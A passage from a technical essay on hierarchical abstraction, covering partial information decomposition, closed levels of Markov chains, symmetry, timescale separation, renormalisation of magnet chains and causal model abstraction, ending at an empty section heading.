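The second fault is the lack of an agreed way to measure the pieces. Ruthenis regards the procedure as a constructive version of partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Their framework divides the information that several sources provide about a target T. For two sources there are four pieces: redundant information R, which each source provides, unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one source provides, and synergistic information S. They must satisfy

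I(X₁;T) = R + U₁

I(X₂;T) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so someone has to supply a measure of one piece, usually R. Three sources have 18 pieces and seven equations, and four sources have 166 pieces and 15 equations. Each piece is distinguished by exactly which groups of sources give access to it.

This vocabulary describes the six-atom animal well. *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) considers secret-sharing schemes in which every group of people knows either the whole secret or nothing about it. Under Williams and Beer's axioms, each such scheme corresponds to a single piece. The six-atom animal is such a scheme, with D as the secret. All of D belongs to the piece that any complete organ provides and no smaller group does, so one label describes both the synergy within organs and the redundancy between them.

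The trouble starts when the same parts hold several pieces of information. *Quantifying unique information*, by Bertschinger and colleagues, gives a decomposition for two sources in which no piece is negative. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that it can't extend to three. They assumed Williams and Beer's three axioms on redundancy:

- The order of the sources makes no difference.
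- The redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Adding a source never increases redundancy, and adding one that contains a source already listed leaves it unchanged.

They also required that no piece be negative, and they adopted the identity axiom, which requires two sources to share exactly as much information about the pair of them as they have about each other.

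The proof uses the three bits that have no perfect condensation: X, Y and their XOR, Z. The target is all three bits. X and Y are independent, so by the identity axiom they share no information about the pair (X, Y). That pair determines Z, so they also share no information about the target. The same holds for the other two pairs. But Y and Z together provide the same 1 bit that X does, and likewise for Y and for Z. These three pieces add up to 3 bits, but the target contains only 2, so another piece must be −1 bit or less.

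Rauh attributes the mismatch to a redundant bit that the framework does not account for. The three variables have 1 bit each but a joint entropy of 2 bits, so one bit is redundant, yet no single variable contains it. Rauh also points out that adding a little noise to Z does not remove the mismatch, provided the sizes of the pieces change continuously with the probabilities.

Later results rely on different assumptions. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems that involve re-encoding invariance, meaning that relabelling a variable's values changes nothing. One theorem weakens the identity axiom to independent identity, which only requires that two independent sources share no information about the pair they form. The other replaces the identity axiom with a target chain rule, under which the information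 two sources share about a target (T₁, T₂) is what they share about T₁ plus what they share about T₂ once T₁ is known.

The chain rule fails even with only two sources, X and Y, and the target (X, Z). Taking X first gives zero, because Y has no information about X, and X adds nothing about Z once X is known. Taking Z first gives 1 bit, because each source determines X once Z is known. The order of the two components shouldn't matter, but it does, again because conditioning on synergistic information creates dependence.

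Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, examined a chain rule for sources. Under this rule, when several groups of sources all gain the same extra source, the enlarged groups share everything that source provides, plus whatever the original groups share once it is known. In the counterexample, C and T are independent coins with values 0 and 1, X₁ is the larger value and X₂ the smaller. When C is 0, X₁ copies T and X₂ is constant, and when C is 1 they swap roles. X₁ and X₂ therefore share no information about T once C is known. Without C, each source provides 0.31 bits about T and the two together provide 0.5, so they must share at least 0.12 bits unless some piece of the decomposition is negative.

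| Result | Number of sources | Conditions that cannot all hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rauh and colleagues | 3 | Williams and Beer's axioms, no negative pieces, identity axiom |
| Matthias and colleagues | 2 or more | no negative pieces, target chain rule, re-encoding invariance |
| Matthias and colleagues | 3 or more | no negative pieces, independent identity, re-encoding invariance |
| Gutknecht | 3 or more | no negative pieces, source chain rule |

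In both of Matthias and colleagues' theorems, any two of the three conditions are compatible, so someone who only wants to measure information can choose which condition to drop. Several established measures allow negative pieces.

Ruthenis can't allow negative pieces of information, because a hierarchy needs actual variables and the entropy of a variable is never negative. If the method for extracting those variables depends only on probabilities, relabelling can't change the result either. With three or more sources, such a method must either treat two independent coins as sharing information about the pair or, as Ruthenis's procedure does, let the pieces add up to the wrong total.

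A reader of Part 1 suggested that decomposing entropy, without a separate target, might be more tractable. The XOR example offers limited encouragement, because its target is the three variables themselves, so it already decomposes their joint entropy. In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, however, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) get a consistent result for this case by changing the sum. They treat the three 1-bit pieces as linked and subtract one copy, which gives 2 bits.

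They also show that no such formula works in general. In both of their systems, the target has three bits, and each bit is available from one source or from the other two jointly. In the first system the bits are independent, so the sources provide 3 bits about the target. In the second, any two of the bits determine the third, so the sources provide only 2. The pieces are identical in both systems, so no function of them can give both totals. This assumes that the size of a piece depends only on which sources provide it, alone or jointly. Matthias and colleagues define the pieces so that they always add up to the total, so under their definition the two systems can't have identical pieces.

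Ruthenis expects the missing measure to be a minor problem in a universe that lends itself to abstraction. That may be right, but nobody has shown that the parts of cells or organisms avoid XOR-like relations.

### Three ways to repair redundancy

Some comments under Part 1 propose keeping redundancy and changing what it applies to. One option is to define it over every group of atoms that is enough to identify a dog. This works for the six-atom animal, where the groups are the organs. It also works fairly well for cells and organisms, because nearly every cell in a dog carries the dog's genome, although a mammal's mature red blood cells do not. One level down, different groups of molecules, such as the proteins in the membrane or the RNA inside, can each be enough to identify the cell's type.

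An observer must already have the concept of a dog to know which groups identify one. Ruthenis would instead search for any division into groups that has a non-trivial natural latent, and expects different divisions to produce different levels. The groups might also overlap. For example, a latent Λ might be recoverable from X₁ and X₂ together, and from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ alone. Mediation is then harder to satisfy because both groups contain X₂. The dependence between the groups given Λ is at least H(X₂|Λ), so an exact latent has to include the complete state of X₂. If two organs shared a blood vessel, the latent for "dog" would have to include the complete state of that vessel.

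Another option is weak redundancy, which requires only that an observer can recover the latent from all the variables except any one:

H(Λ | all variables except Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

A dog easily meets this condition, since it is still recognisable with one molecule or cell missing. A version of the uniqueness theorem still holds. If one latent is an exact mediator, the uncertainty it leaves about any weakly redundant latent is at most the sum of the redundant latent's errors, one for each variable. With trillions of cells, each error would have to be below about a trillionth of a bit for the bound to be useful.

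Weak redundancy also allows latents that contain too much detail. In the six-atom animal, any five atoms determine the sixth, so the complete state of all six is weakly redundant. That state is also trivially a mediator, so by uniqueness it is the only exact latent, and it is no simpler than the atoms themselves. D alone doesn't qualify because it leaves 3 bits of dependence among the atoms. A real organism would probably have a similar problem. The molecules in a cell constrain one another closely, so a latent that explained all their dependence would need a great deal of detail about every cell. It would combine molecules, cells and organism in one variable instead of separating them into levels.

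The last option is to leave synergy out, as condensation does, and accept a worse score. No two atoms in the six-atom animal share information, so with one notebook per atom, a question about all of them takes 6 bits instead of 4, and D does not appear. But if the given variables are the organs, a perfect condensation exists and D is one of its latents. So leaving synergy out is reasonable once someone has identified the units. Condensation can find what the cells of an organism have in common, but probably not what makes a collection of molecules a cell.

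One reader suggested keeping synergy but recording Z as an effect of X and Y, so the model stores only two of the three bits. Ruthenis found this workable but inelegant. In the XOR example, the probabilities give no reason to treat Z as the effect, since any two bits determine the third.

### Parts that do not stay the same

Each of these repairs starts from a fixed list of parts. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* considers wholes that have no such list. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five live cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. After 12 steps it occupies an entirely different part of the grid, so no fixed set of grid cells has the glider as its latent. A circuit that adds two bits could be made of logic gates or water channels, so it has no standard list of components to abstract from.

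Learning methods usually assume many samples from one structure, but in these cases the structure changes from sample to sample. Ruthenis observes that a high-level description gives almost no information about the laws of the level below, because so many different lower levels could implement it. This is a problem for nesting, which requires a single function from the lower level to the higher. Ruthenis tried defining the whole as a function of the entire world, but had to build a custom function for nearly every arrangement of the parts.

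Alternatively, an agent could keep a probability distribution over structures. An agent that sees a dog would strongly expect a head and four legs, allow for three legs, and practically rule out twenty heads. Ruthenis also uses this approach to replace the clunky treatment of Shamir's scheme. To recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, the agent would try different transformations of its data, starting with the most probable, until it found a known pattern. Ruthenis calls this ability "truesight" and compares it to image-recognition networks, which apply the same detector at every position in a picture.

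Ruthenis derives the distribution by imagining a computer powerful enough to calculate the joint probabilities of all possible abstractions. An embedded agent would have to approximate this. In the *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis asks for functions from molecules to cells, from cells to a person and from people to a nation, and describes truesight as not yet formalised. Ruthenis also identifies a circular dependence, in which an agent needs many samples of the same structure to learn an abstraction, but already needs some abstractions to recognise which samples have the same structure. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for solving this problem.

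Readers of Part 2 suggested two ways to begin. One is to look for parts of the data that stand out, such as the grid cells that change over a thousand steps, which would reveal the glider's trail without a search through transformations. The other is to add variables that control how the others depend on each other. As such a variable changes, the error of one dependency diagram rises and another's falls. For the glider, the controlling variable would be its position, which determines which grid cells to examine, but the observer would still have to discover that the glider has a position.

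## When a coarse description predicts its own future

A glider in the Game of Life has no fixed set of cells. But someone who knows its position, direction and stage in its four-step cycle can work out where it will be after a hundred steps without tracking any cells, provided nothing gets in its way. This suggests testing a higher level by whether a coarse description contains enough information to predict its own future, rather than by what information the parts share. This test, called predictive agreement, does not require individual parts to carry information about the whole. For example, the number of molecules in one half of a box could pass, although no single molecule reveals it.

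### Lumping the states of a Markov chain

The simplest setting is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. Write P(x→y) for the probability of moving from x to y in one step. For the groups of states in a coarse-graining to form a Markov chain of their own from any starting point, every state in a group must have the same chance of moving into each group:

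Σ P(x→y) = Σ P(x′→y), summing over the states y in group B

for any x and x′ in the same group, and for every group B. Mathematicians call a chain that meets this condition lumpable.

In this example, a single room has a lamp, which its occupant uses more when the room is cold. Each row of the table is a possible present state of the room, and each column is a possible state an hour later.

| | Warm, lamp on | Warm, lamp off | Cold, lamp on | Cold, lamp off |
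|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm, lamp on** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Warm, lamp off** | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Cold, lamp on** | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Cold, lamp off** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each warm state leads to a cold one with probability 0.1, and each cold state leads to a warm one with the same probability. The temperature is therefore a two-state chain that flips with probability 0.1, and knowing the lamp's state does not improve a forecast of the temperature. The lamp's current state, however, is not enough to predict its next state, because a lamp that is on stays on with probability 0.5 in a warm room and 0.9 in a cold one. We can therefore justify keeping the temperature and discarding the lamp by their dynamics, though not by entropy alone.

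A lumping of a lumping is also a lumping. Suppose c₁ lumps detailed states x into middle states y with transition probabilities Q, and c₂ lumps the middle states into top states z with transition probabilities R. Because c₁ is a lumping, the chance of moving from x into a top state z′ is the sum of Q(c₁(x)→y′) over the middle states y′ in z′. Because c₂ is a lumping, that sum equals R(c₂(c₁(x))→z′). The chance therefore depends on x only through its top state, as lumpability requires.

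Conversely, if two levels are both lumpings of the detailed chain, and the coarser is a function of the finer, then the coarser is also a lumping of the finer. So an agent that has checked each level against the detailed chain doesn't need to check the levels against each other.

### Two machines for one process

Predicting a coarse process from its own states may require some memory of earlier ones. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) covers such cases using computational mechanics, which models time series as the output of simple machines. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts as well as the entire past does.

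A coarser description can need a larger machine. Suppose a cat is outside, awake indoors or asleep indoors. If it is outside or awake, it is equally likely to be in any of the three states an hour later. If it is asleep, it goes outside with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays asleep. The full process has two causal states, "asleep" and "not asleep". Suppose an observer sees only whether the cat is outside. The longer the cat has been indoors, the more likely it is to be asleep. The probability that it will be outside an hour later is 0.33 when it is outside, 0.22 after it has been seen indoors once, then 0.15 and 0.12, approaching 0.1. The observer has to count the hours since the cat was last outside, so the coarse process has infinitely many causal states. Rosas and colleagues use a three-state chain of this type to show that the machines of different levels may not fit together at all.

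Every coarse process Z has two machines, both of which group past histories by what they predict about Z's future. The ε-machine groups the histories of Z itself, while the υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying") groups the detailed histories. For the cat, the υ-machine has two states and the ε-machine has infinitely many.

| Type of closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | Z's own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does |
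| Causal | the states of Z's ε-machine and υ-machine correspond one to one |
| Computational | Z's causal states are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the level below |

A coarse description Z of a detailed process X is a closed level when it is informationally closed, meaning that once Z's past is known, X's past gives no further information about Z's future. In symbols, I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

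Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of detailed histories that keeps all the information they hold about Z's future. If Z is informationally closed, its own causal states predict that future equally well, so they must contain everything in the υ-machine. They are also the coarsest grouping of Z's past that predicts this well, so they match the υ-machine, which is what causal closure requires.

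For coarse-grainings of the present state, both kinds of closure imply computational closure. If two histories give the same prediction for X's future, they also give the same prediction for the future of anything computed from X, so the υ-machine is a coarse-graining of X's ε-machine. If the level is closed, its own ε-machine is also a coarse-graining of X's ε-machine. An agent can then obtain the higher-level theory by simplifying the lower-level one, without collecting data at the higher level.

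Computational closure alone does not guarantee informational closure. One of their four-state examples is equivalent to a device that draws each coin flip one step ahead, so its state consists of the current face and the next one. An observer who sees only the current face sees a sequence of fair, independent flips, whose ε-machine has a single state and is therefore trivially a coarse-graining of the lower-level machine. But the full state determines the next face, so the observer lacks one bit of information about it. The example also depends on how the device starts. If its first hidden flip is always heads, the second face is no longer random, and the single-state model is wrong. Lumpability in the sense used above holds from any starting point, so informational closure is the more robust property.

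Rosas and colleagues point out that causal closure, as they define it, supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description is complete or if interventions leave its conditional probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, despite its name, causal closure is a statement about prediction.

### Levels with nothing in them

Closure is easy to achieve in uninteresting ways. A constant is a closed level, and so is the complete detailed state. A component of pure noise is also closed, because nothing predicts it. Two exact copies of one process count as two closed levels.

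Rosas and colleagues deal with the last two cases by comparing machines instead of variables. Noise and a constant have the same one-state machine, and the two copies also share a machine, so each pair counts once. Other researchers still have doubts. *Emergence* (2025), a review of several sciences, finds it unclear how the closures relate to novelty. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which proposes a rival theory, objects that a level can be completely consistent with the one below and still contribute nothing causally.

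A coarse description that is not a lumping can also predict its own future if the observer remembers past observations. Suppose a system cycles through the states a, b, c and d, and an observer can only tell whether the state is in the first half of the cycle or the second. Grouping the states into these halves is not a lumping, because a leads to b in the same half, while b leads to c in the other. But an observer who remembers the last two observations can predict the next one perfectly, so the coarse process is informationally closed.

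This problem arises in any finite deterministic system that has been running forever. Every function of the system's state is periodic, so its past determines its future, and every coarse-graining, however arbitrary, counts as a closed level under the definition. The definition allows unlimited memory, which an embedded agent does not have, so for a small agent the number of causal states matters as well as closure.

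### Counting molecules and tracking a walker

One case study is the Ehrenfest model of a gas. Two connected chambers contain n molecules, and at each step a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so the count is a closed level. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts. A simulation that tracks only the count is exact, and adding detail about individual molecules cannot improve it.

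In a second study, a walker moves at random around a network of five tightly linked communities, two with 10 nodes each and three with 20. The bottom level of description is the node, with 80 states. The next is the community, with 5 states. This level is closed because all the nodes within a community have the same links to the outside. The top level is community size, with 2 states, and it is also closed because communities of the same size behave alike.

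For example, suppose links within a community are a hundred times as strong as links between communities. A walker in a small community then moves to a large one on 6.2 per cent of its moves, regardless of which small community or node it is in. A walker in a large community moves to a small one on 1.0 per cent of its moves. This complete stack passes the tests for nesting and predictive agreement, though it relies on links of each kind being exactly equal in strength.

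Rosas and colleagues conclude that the closed coarse-grainings of a system form a lattice, meaning that any two levels have a finest closed level above both and a coarsest closed level below both. But combining two closed levels doesn't always give a closed level, so their further claim that this is a sublattice of the lattice of all coarse-grainings is too strong. Suppose two neighbouring houses each switch between warm and cold with probability 0.1 an hour. A hidden valve, which resets at random every hour, determines whether their next switches always or never coincide. Each house's temperature is a closed level, since the valve doesn't change that house's chance of switching. The two temperatures together are not a closed level, because someone who also knows the valve's position can predict the pair about 0.15 bits better than someone who knows only the temperatures.

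A lattice still exists, but the coarsest closed level that contains both houses must include the valve. The XOR-like dependence that caused problems for redundancy also occurs in how the system changes over time, so an agent could model each house perfectly and still be wrong about how they change together.

Closed levels are hard to find. A system with five states has 52 possible coarse-grainings, and one with ten has 115,975. Most are not lumpable, because grouping a Markov chain's states usually destroys the Markov property. Some algorithms find the lumpable ones from known transition probabilities, and others look for approximate lumpings in noisy data. But Rosas and colleagues regard estimating the ε-machines of large systems as the main practical limitation of their theory.

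### Levels that come from symmetry

A later paper by Rosas, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), gives a reason for whole families of closed levels to exist. A symmetry of the dynamics is a rearrangement of the states that leaves all the transition probabilities unchanged. If a set of symmetries of a Markov chain forms a group in the mathematical sense, merging the states that those symmetries turn into one another gives a closed level. Smaller groups within a larger one give finer levels, so the subgroups supply a hierarchy.

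In the Ehrenfest model, swapping any two molecules is a symmetry. Ignoring all such swaps leaves only the count. Suppose 20 of the 40 molecules are red and 20 are blue, and colour has no effect on their motion. Ignoring only swaps between molecules of the same colour leaves one count for each colour, with 441 possible combinations. This level lies between the 1.1 trillion arrangements and the 41 totals, and all three levels are closed.

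Rosas also tests the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose neurons settle into one of several stored patterns. The network has 20 × 20 neurons and stores the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One closed level records which letter the network is approaching, and a finer one also records whether the letter is mirrored. Levels based on symmetry predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings of the same size did.

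A small observer can save a great deal of computation by tracking only the count. Suppose someone tracks the 40 molecules through noisy sensors, one per molecule. Updating beliefs about all the arrangements takes about 2⁸⁰ operations, or around fourteen days on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. The same computer can update beliefs about the count in at most a few femtoseconds. However, this faster method uses only the total of the sensor readings, and in this model the individual readings contain more information about the count. The resulting beliefs are correct for someone who knows only the totals, but less precise than the best possible ones.

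Symmetry is sufficient for a closed level but not necessary. The room with the lamp has a closed temperature level even though swapping "on" and "off" changes the probabilities. Exact symmetry also describes molecules much better than cells or people, which are rarely interchangeable.

### Closed levels that are not natural latents

Closed levels and natural latents are different, as the room's temperature shows. The room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and its temperature flips with probability 0.1 an hour. Warm can follow cold and cold can follow warm, so the joint probability table for two successive temperatures has no zeros and no blocks. The only exact redundant latent is then a constant, which leaves 0.53 bits of dependence between the two temperatures. The first temperature trivially mediates between them, but its redundancy error is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits, where H(p) is the entropy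 of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. Temperatures ten hours apart share only 0.008 bits of information, but the level is still closed because closure only requires that nothing else predict its future better.

The opposite failure occurs on the street from the first section, where a cold house warms up if both its neighbours are warm. Each house's temperature is a natural latent of its two rooms, but predicting its future requires the neighbours' temperatures too. The ten temperatures together are a closed level, but the number of warm houses, K, is not, because five warm houses can stay five or become ten depending on which houses are warm.

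Closed levels can also be synergistic. Under "rule 150", one of the case studies, cells in a ring are each 0 or 1, and a cell's next value is 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among the cell and its two neighbours. Whether the ring contains an odd or even number of 1s never changes, because each cell is counted in three of the next values, and three is odd. This parity is therefore a closed level, but it is as far from redundant as a variable can be, because knowing any nine cells of a ten-cell ring doesn't reveal it.

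The dynamics also help with the problem that ten coins have 1,023 synergistic variables, one for each set of coins. On a ring of ten cells under rule 150, a short calculation shows that only three of the 1,023 parities determine their own next value: the parity of all ten cells, of the five even-numbered cells and of the five odd-numbered cells. Looking for synergistic variables that predict themselves may therefore be a better way to find wholes than listing all of them. The answer depends on the rule. Rule 60 adds each cell to only one neighbour, so the total parity stays even after the first step.

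### Where slow variables bring the two together

Wentworth and Lorell describe a case where a variable that predicts itself is also a natural latent. A Markov chain has timescale separation if, over some number of steps T, one component of its state almost certainly stays the same while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The slow component can then be determined from either the first state or the state T steps later, and the two states are nearly independent given that component. Wentworth and Lorell argue for this intuitively and don't include a calculation, but the calculation is easy.

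Suppose a room's temperature flips with probability 0.0001 each hour, and its lamp flips independently with probability 0.1 each hour. The temperature and the lamp are both closed levels. The variables are the room's complete states at two times, and the latent is the temperature at the first time.

| Time between states | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.53 bits | 0.001 bits |
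| 10 hours | 0.008 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 hours | practically 0 | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 hours | practically 0 | 0.44 bits |

After one hour, the lamp's current state still provides information about its earlier one, so the temperature doesn't account for everything the earlier and later states share. After 1,000 hours, the temperature itself has often changed. In between, both errors are small and the temperature is a good natural latent. The lamp is never a good natural latent in that range, although it is just as closed.

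The natural latent depends on the time between observations. Over a few seconds, it includes both the lamp and the temperature. Over ten hours it is the temperature alone, and over several years it is a constant. These latents nest, because the temperature is part of the lamp-and-temperature pair. A system with many well-separated timescales would have more levels, with higher levels corresponding to longer times between observations. If a system changes at every speed, with no gap between fast and slow, no time between observations makes both errors small.

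### Renormalising a row of magnets

Renormalisation, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a much older method for moving between levels. Physicists repeatedly remove fine detail from a model and work out which model describes what is left. In the simplest case, the new model describes it exactly.

The one-dimensional Ising model is a row of magnets, or spins, each of which points up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁), so a larger coupling K makes neighbours more likely to agree. Now remove every second spin. Summing over the spin s₂ between s₁ and s₃ gives

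e^(K(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁+s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they disagree. It has only two values, so one new coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃, with a constant factor, reproduces it exactly. The ratio of the two values gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as

tanh K′ = tanh² K

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling. If K = 1, the coupling is 0.66 after the first step and 0.35 after the second. Keeping every fourth spin in a single step gives tanh K′ = tanh⁴ K, so the new coupling K′ is also 0.35. The two routes agree because tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins, and correlations multiply along a chain.

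Read from left to right, the row is a two-state Markov chain that flips with probability (1 − tanh K)/2 at each step. The temperature that flips with probability 0.1 each hour is the same kind of chain, with K = 1.10 and hours in place of positions, and removing every second spin is equivalent to checking the temperature every second hour. Descriptions of the same row at different resolutions can agree in this way even if no spin carries information about a larger group.

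Rosas and colleagues interpret computational closure in a similar way. They treat a level's ε-machine as its theory, and a level is closed when simplifying the lower level's theory gives the same result as simplifying the data and then building a theory from them. This is an interpretation, and their theorems do not cover the removal of spins. One of their case studies shows that the energy of an Ising model is a closed level as the spins flip at random, but it assumes that every spin interacts equally with every other. The result fails for a ring of spins that interact only with their neighbors. For example, a ring with one down spin and seven up spins has the same energy as a ring with four up spins next to four down spins, but flipping one spin can lower the energy only in the first ring.

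### Why two dimensions need truncation

On a square grid, each spin has four neighbours. If alternate spins are removed in a chessboard pattern, each removed spin leaves a factor of 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)), which takes three different values that no single coupling can reproduce. The exact result needs a coupling between nearest neighbours on the new grid, another between diagonal neighbours, and a third that involves four spins at once. At K = 0.44, these couplings are about 0.27, 0.14 and −0.04. The next step starts from all three and generates more couplings over longer distances, as does every step after it.

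A usable calculation has to truncate the list, and the answer depends on how we truncate it. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 shows that large-scale order appears on the grid when K exceeds 0.441. If we keep only the nearest-neighbour coupling at each step, K always shrinks, and the calculation wrongly predicts that order never appears. If we add the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour coupling and drop the four-spin term, the calculation predicts order above 0.507, about 15 per cent too high. Each truncated step still has a simple law, but the laws at different steps no longer describe exactly the same system.

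How much needs truncating depends on what the summary keeps. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2018), Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed choosing the summary of each block of spins to have as much mutual information as possible with the spins beyond a buffer zone around the block. This is close to Wentworth's 2020 condition, except that the summary has a fixed size and need not capture everything. In a row of magnets, a block of three spins affects distant ones only through its two end spins. If the summary must be a single spin and K = 1, either end spin has about 15 per cent more information about far-away spins on both sides than the middle one.

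Lenggenhager and colleagues followed this up in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2020), proving that a summary that keeps all the information about the distant surroundings doesn't increase the range of the couplings. So a summary that is good by the standards of natural abstraction theory also tends to have simple laws. But someone still has to choose the blocks and the maximum size of each block's summary.

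### How errors grow when levels are only nearly closed

Outside such examples, closure is approximate. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures the error as the distance between the two answers that predictive agreement requires to be the same. Forecasters need to know how this one-step error builds up over successive steps.

For probabilities, it builds up at most linearly. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, approximate a large Markov chain by a small one, then use fixed weights to spread the small chain's probabilities back over the detailed states. They measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between true and approximate probabilities, which gives at most 2. After k steps,

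error ≤ initial error + k × one-step error

Applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never increases the difference between them, so each step adds at most one new one-step error. The one-step bound can't be improved in general, because some starting distribution attains it. With a one-step error of 0.02, the guarantee becomes useless after 100 steps.

The same reasoning applies to predictions of the groups alone, though the actual error is often much smaller. Suppose a warm room cools with probability 0.11 if its lamp is on and 0.09 if it is off, a cold room warms with probability 0.1, and a forecaster uses 0.1 throughout. The one-step error is at most 0.02. But the simplified chain shrinks any earlier error by a fifth at each step, so the total cannot exceed 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Even if the lamp is always on, the actual error levels off at about 0.05. For a slow variable,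 earlier errors shrink very little at each step, so the one-step error must be correspondingly smaller to keep the total under the same limit.

Errors also add across levels. If the houses are closed relative to the rooms to within ε₁ per step, and the street is closed relative to the houses to within ε₂, then the street is closed relative to the rooms to within ε₁ + ε₂. Grouping states never increases the difference between two distributions, so the first error cannot grow when houses are grouped into the street. A stack of m levels, each with a one-step error of ε relative to the level below, therefore has an error of at most kmε at the top after k steps. This bound is much better than the doubling bound for repeated natural latents, though the two errors have different units.

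Predictions of a definite value can go wrong much faster. If the high-level law doubles any difference between two starting values at each step, as chaotic systems roughly do, a one-step error of 0.001 can grow to about 1 after ten steps. New observations can reset the error, so a nearly closed level is still useful if the agent can make them before the error grows too large.

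## Interventions and causal models at several levels

An observer can rely on any correlation that lasts, but an agent also has to know which correlations will still hold after it acts. For example, a room's thermometer reading predicts how many people will take off their coats. But as Rischel and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, someone can also set the reading by taping the needle in place, which doesn't make anyone warmer. Even at a closed level, forecasts are only guaranteed to be good if nobody disturbs the system.

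### Why total cholesterol has no definite effect

Doctors once thought that total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes how researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol, and how different experiments reached opposite conclusions. In the paper's simplified account, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which makes heart disease more likely, and HDL, which makes it less likely.

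Suppose a patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL. A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 180 and a risk score of 80. A doctor can raise the total to 200 by adding 20 to LDL, which raises the risk score to 100, or by adding 20 to HDL, which lowers it to 60. "Set total cholesterol to 200" therefore describes many actions with different effects, and interventional agreement fails.

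Total cholesterol can still be a good predictor. If LDL and HDL vary independently across patients, with standard deviations of 30 and 10, the total has a correlation of 0.8 with the risk score, because most of its variation comes from LDL. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) uses a version of this example to argue that neither "total cholesterol causes heart disease" nor "heart disease causes total cholesterol" is a valid causal model of the pair.

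### Causal models and exact transformations

A causal model, as Rubenstein and colleagues define it, consists of a set of equations, a probability distribution, and a list of allowed interventions. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of other variables and an outside influence. The probability distribution is over these outside influences. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

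In one of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on half the time, daylight comes through the window half the time, and the room is lit if any of the three sources is active. The only allowed interventions are removing one or both bulbs. The room is lit with probability 7/8 if nobody intervenes, 3/4 without the first bulb, and 1/2 without either. A causal model gives a separate distribution for each allowed intervention.

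To compare a detailed model with a coarse one, we need a coarse-graining τ from detailed states to coarse states and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i)), for every allowed i

where X is the detailed state and Y the coarse one. This is interventional agreement for a stated list of actions. Every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, and ω must preserve order: if one detailed intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. Without this condition, doing nothing at the lower level could correspond to an intervention at the higher one. For example, if two variables always cancel out, their sum is zero although nobody has touched it, and the probabilities alone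 can't distinguish this from someone setting the sum to zero.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages can qualify. Suppose there are n causes and m effects, each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and each cause's weights across all the effects add up to the same number a. Then

average effect = (an/m) × average cause + noise

so only the average of the causes matters. Total cholesterol breaks this rule because LDL has a weight of +1 and HDL has a weight of −1. The allowed interventions must also set all the causes at once. Setting just one of them leaves the average free to vary, which doesn't correspond to any intervention on the average.

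Their third type of example replaces a process with its equilibrium. Suppose two adjoining rooms leak heat. Each room's temperature, in degrees above the outdoor temperature, is half the other room's temperature an hour earlier plus a constant contribution from its own heater. At equilibrium, T₁ = T₂/2 + E₁ and T₂ = T₁/2 + E₂, where T is a room's temperature and E is its heater's contribution. If someone holds the second room at 8 degrees indefinitely, the first settles at 4 + E₁, as the equilibrium model predicts. The equilibrium model contains a causal loop, although every cause in the detailed model comes before its effect.

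### Stricter kinds of abstraction

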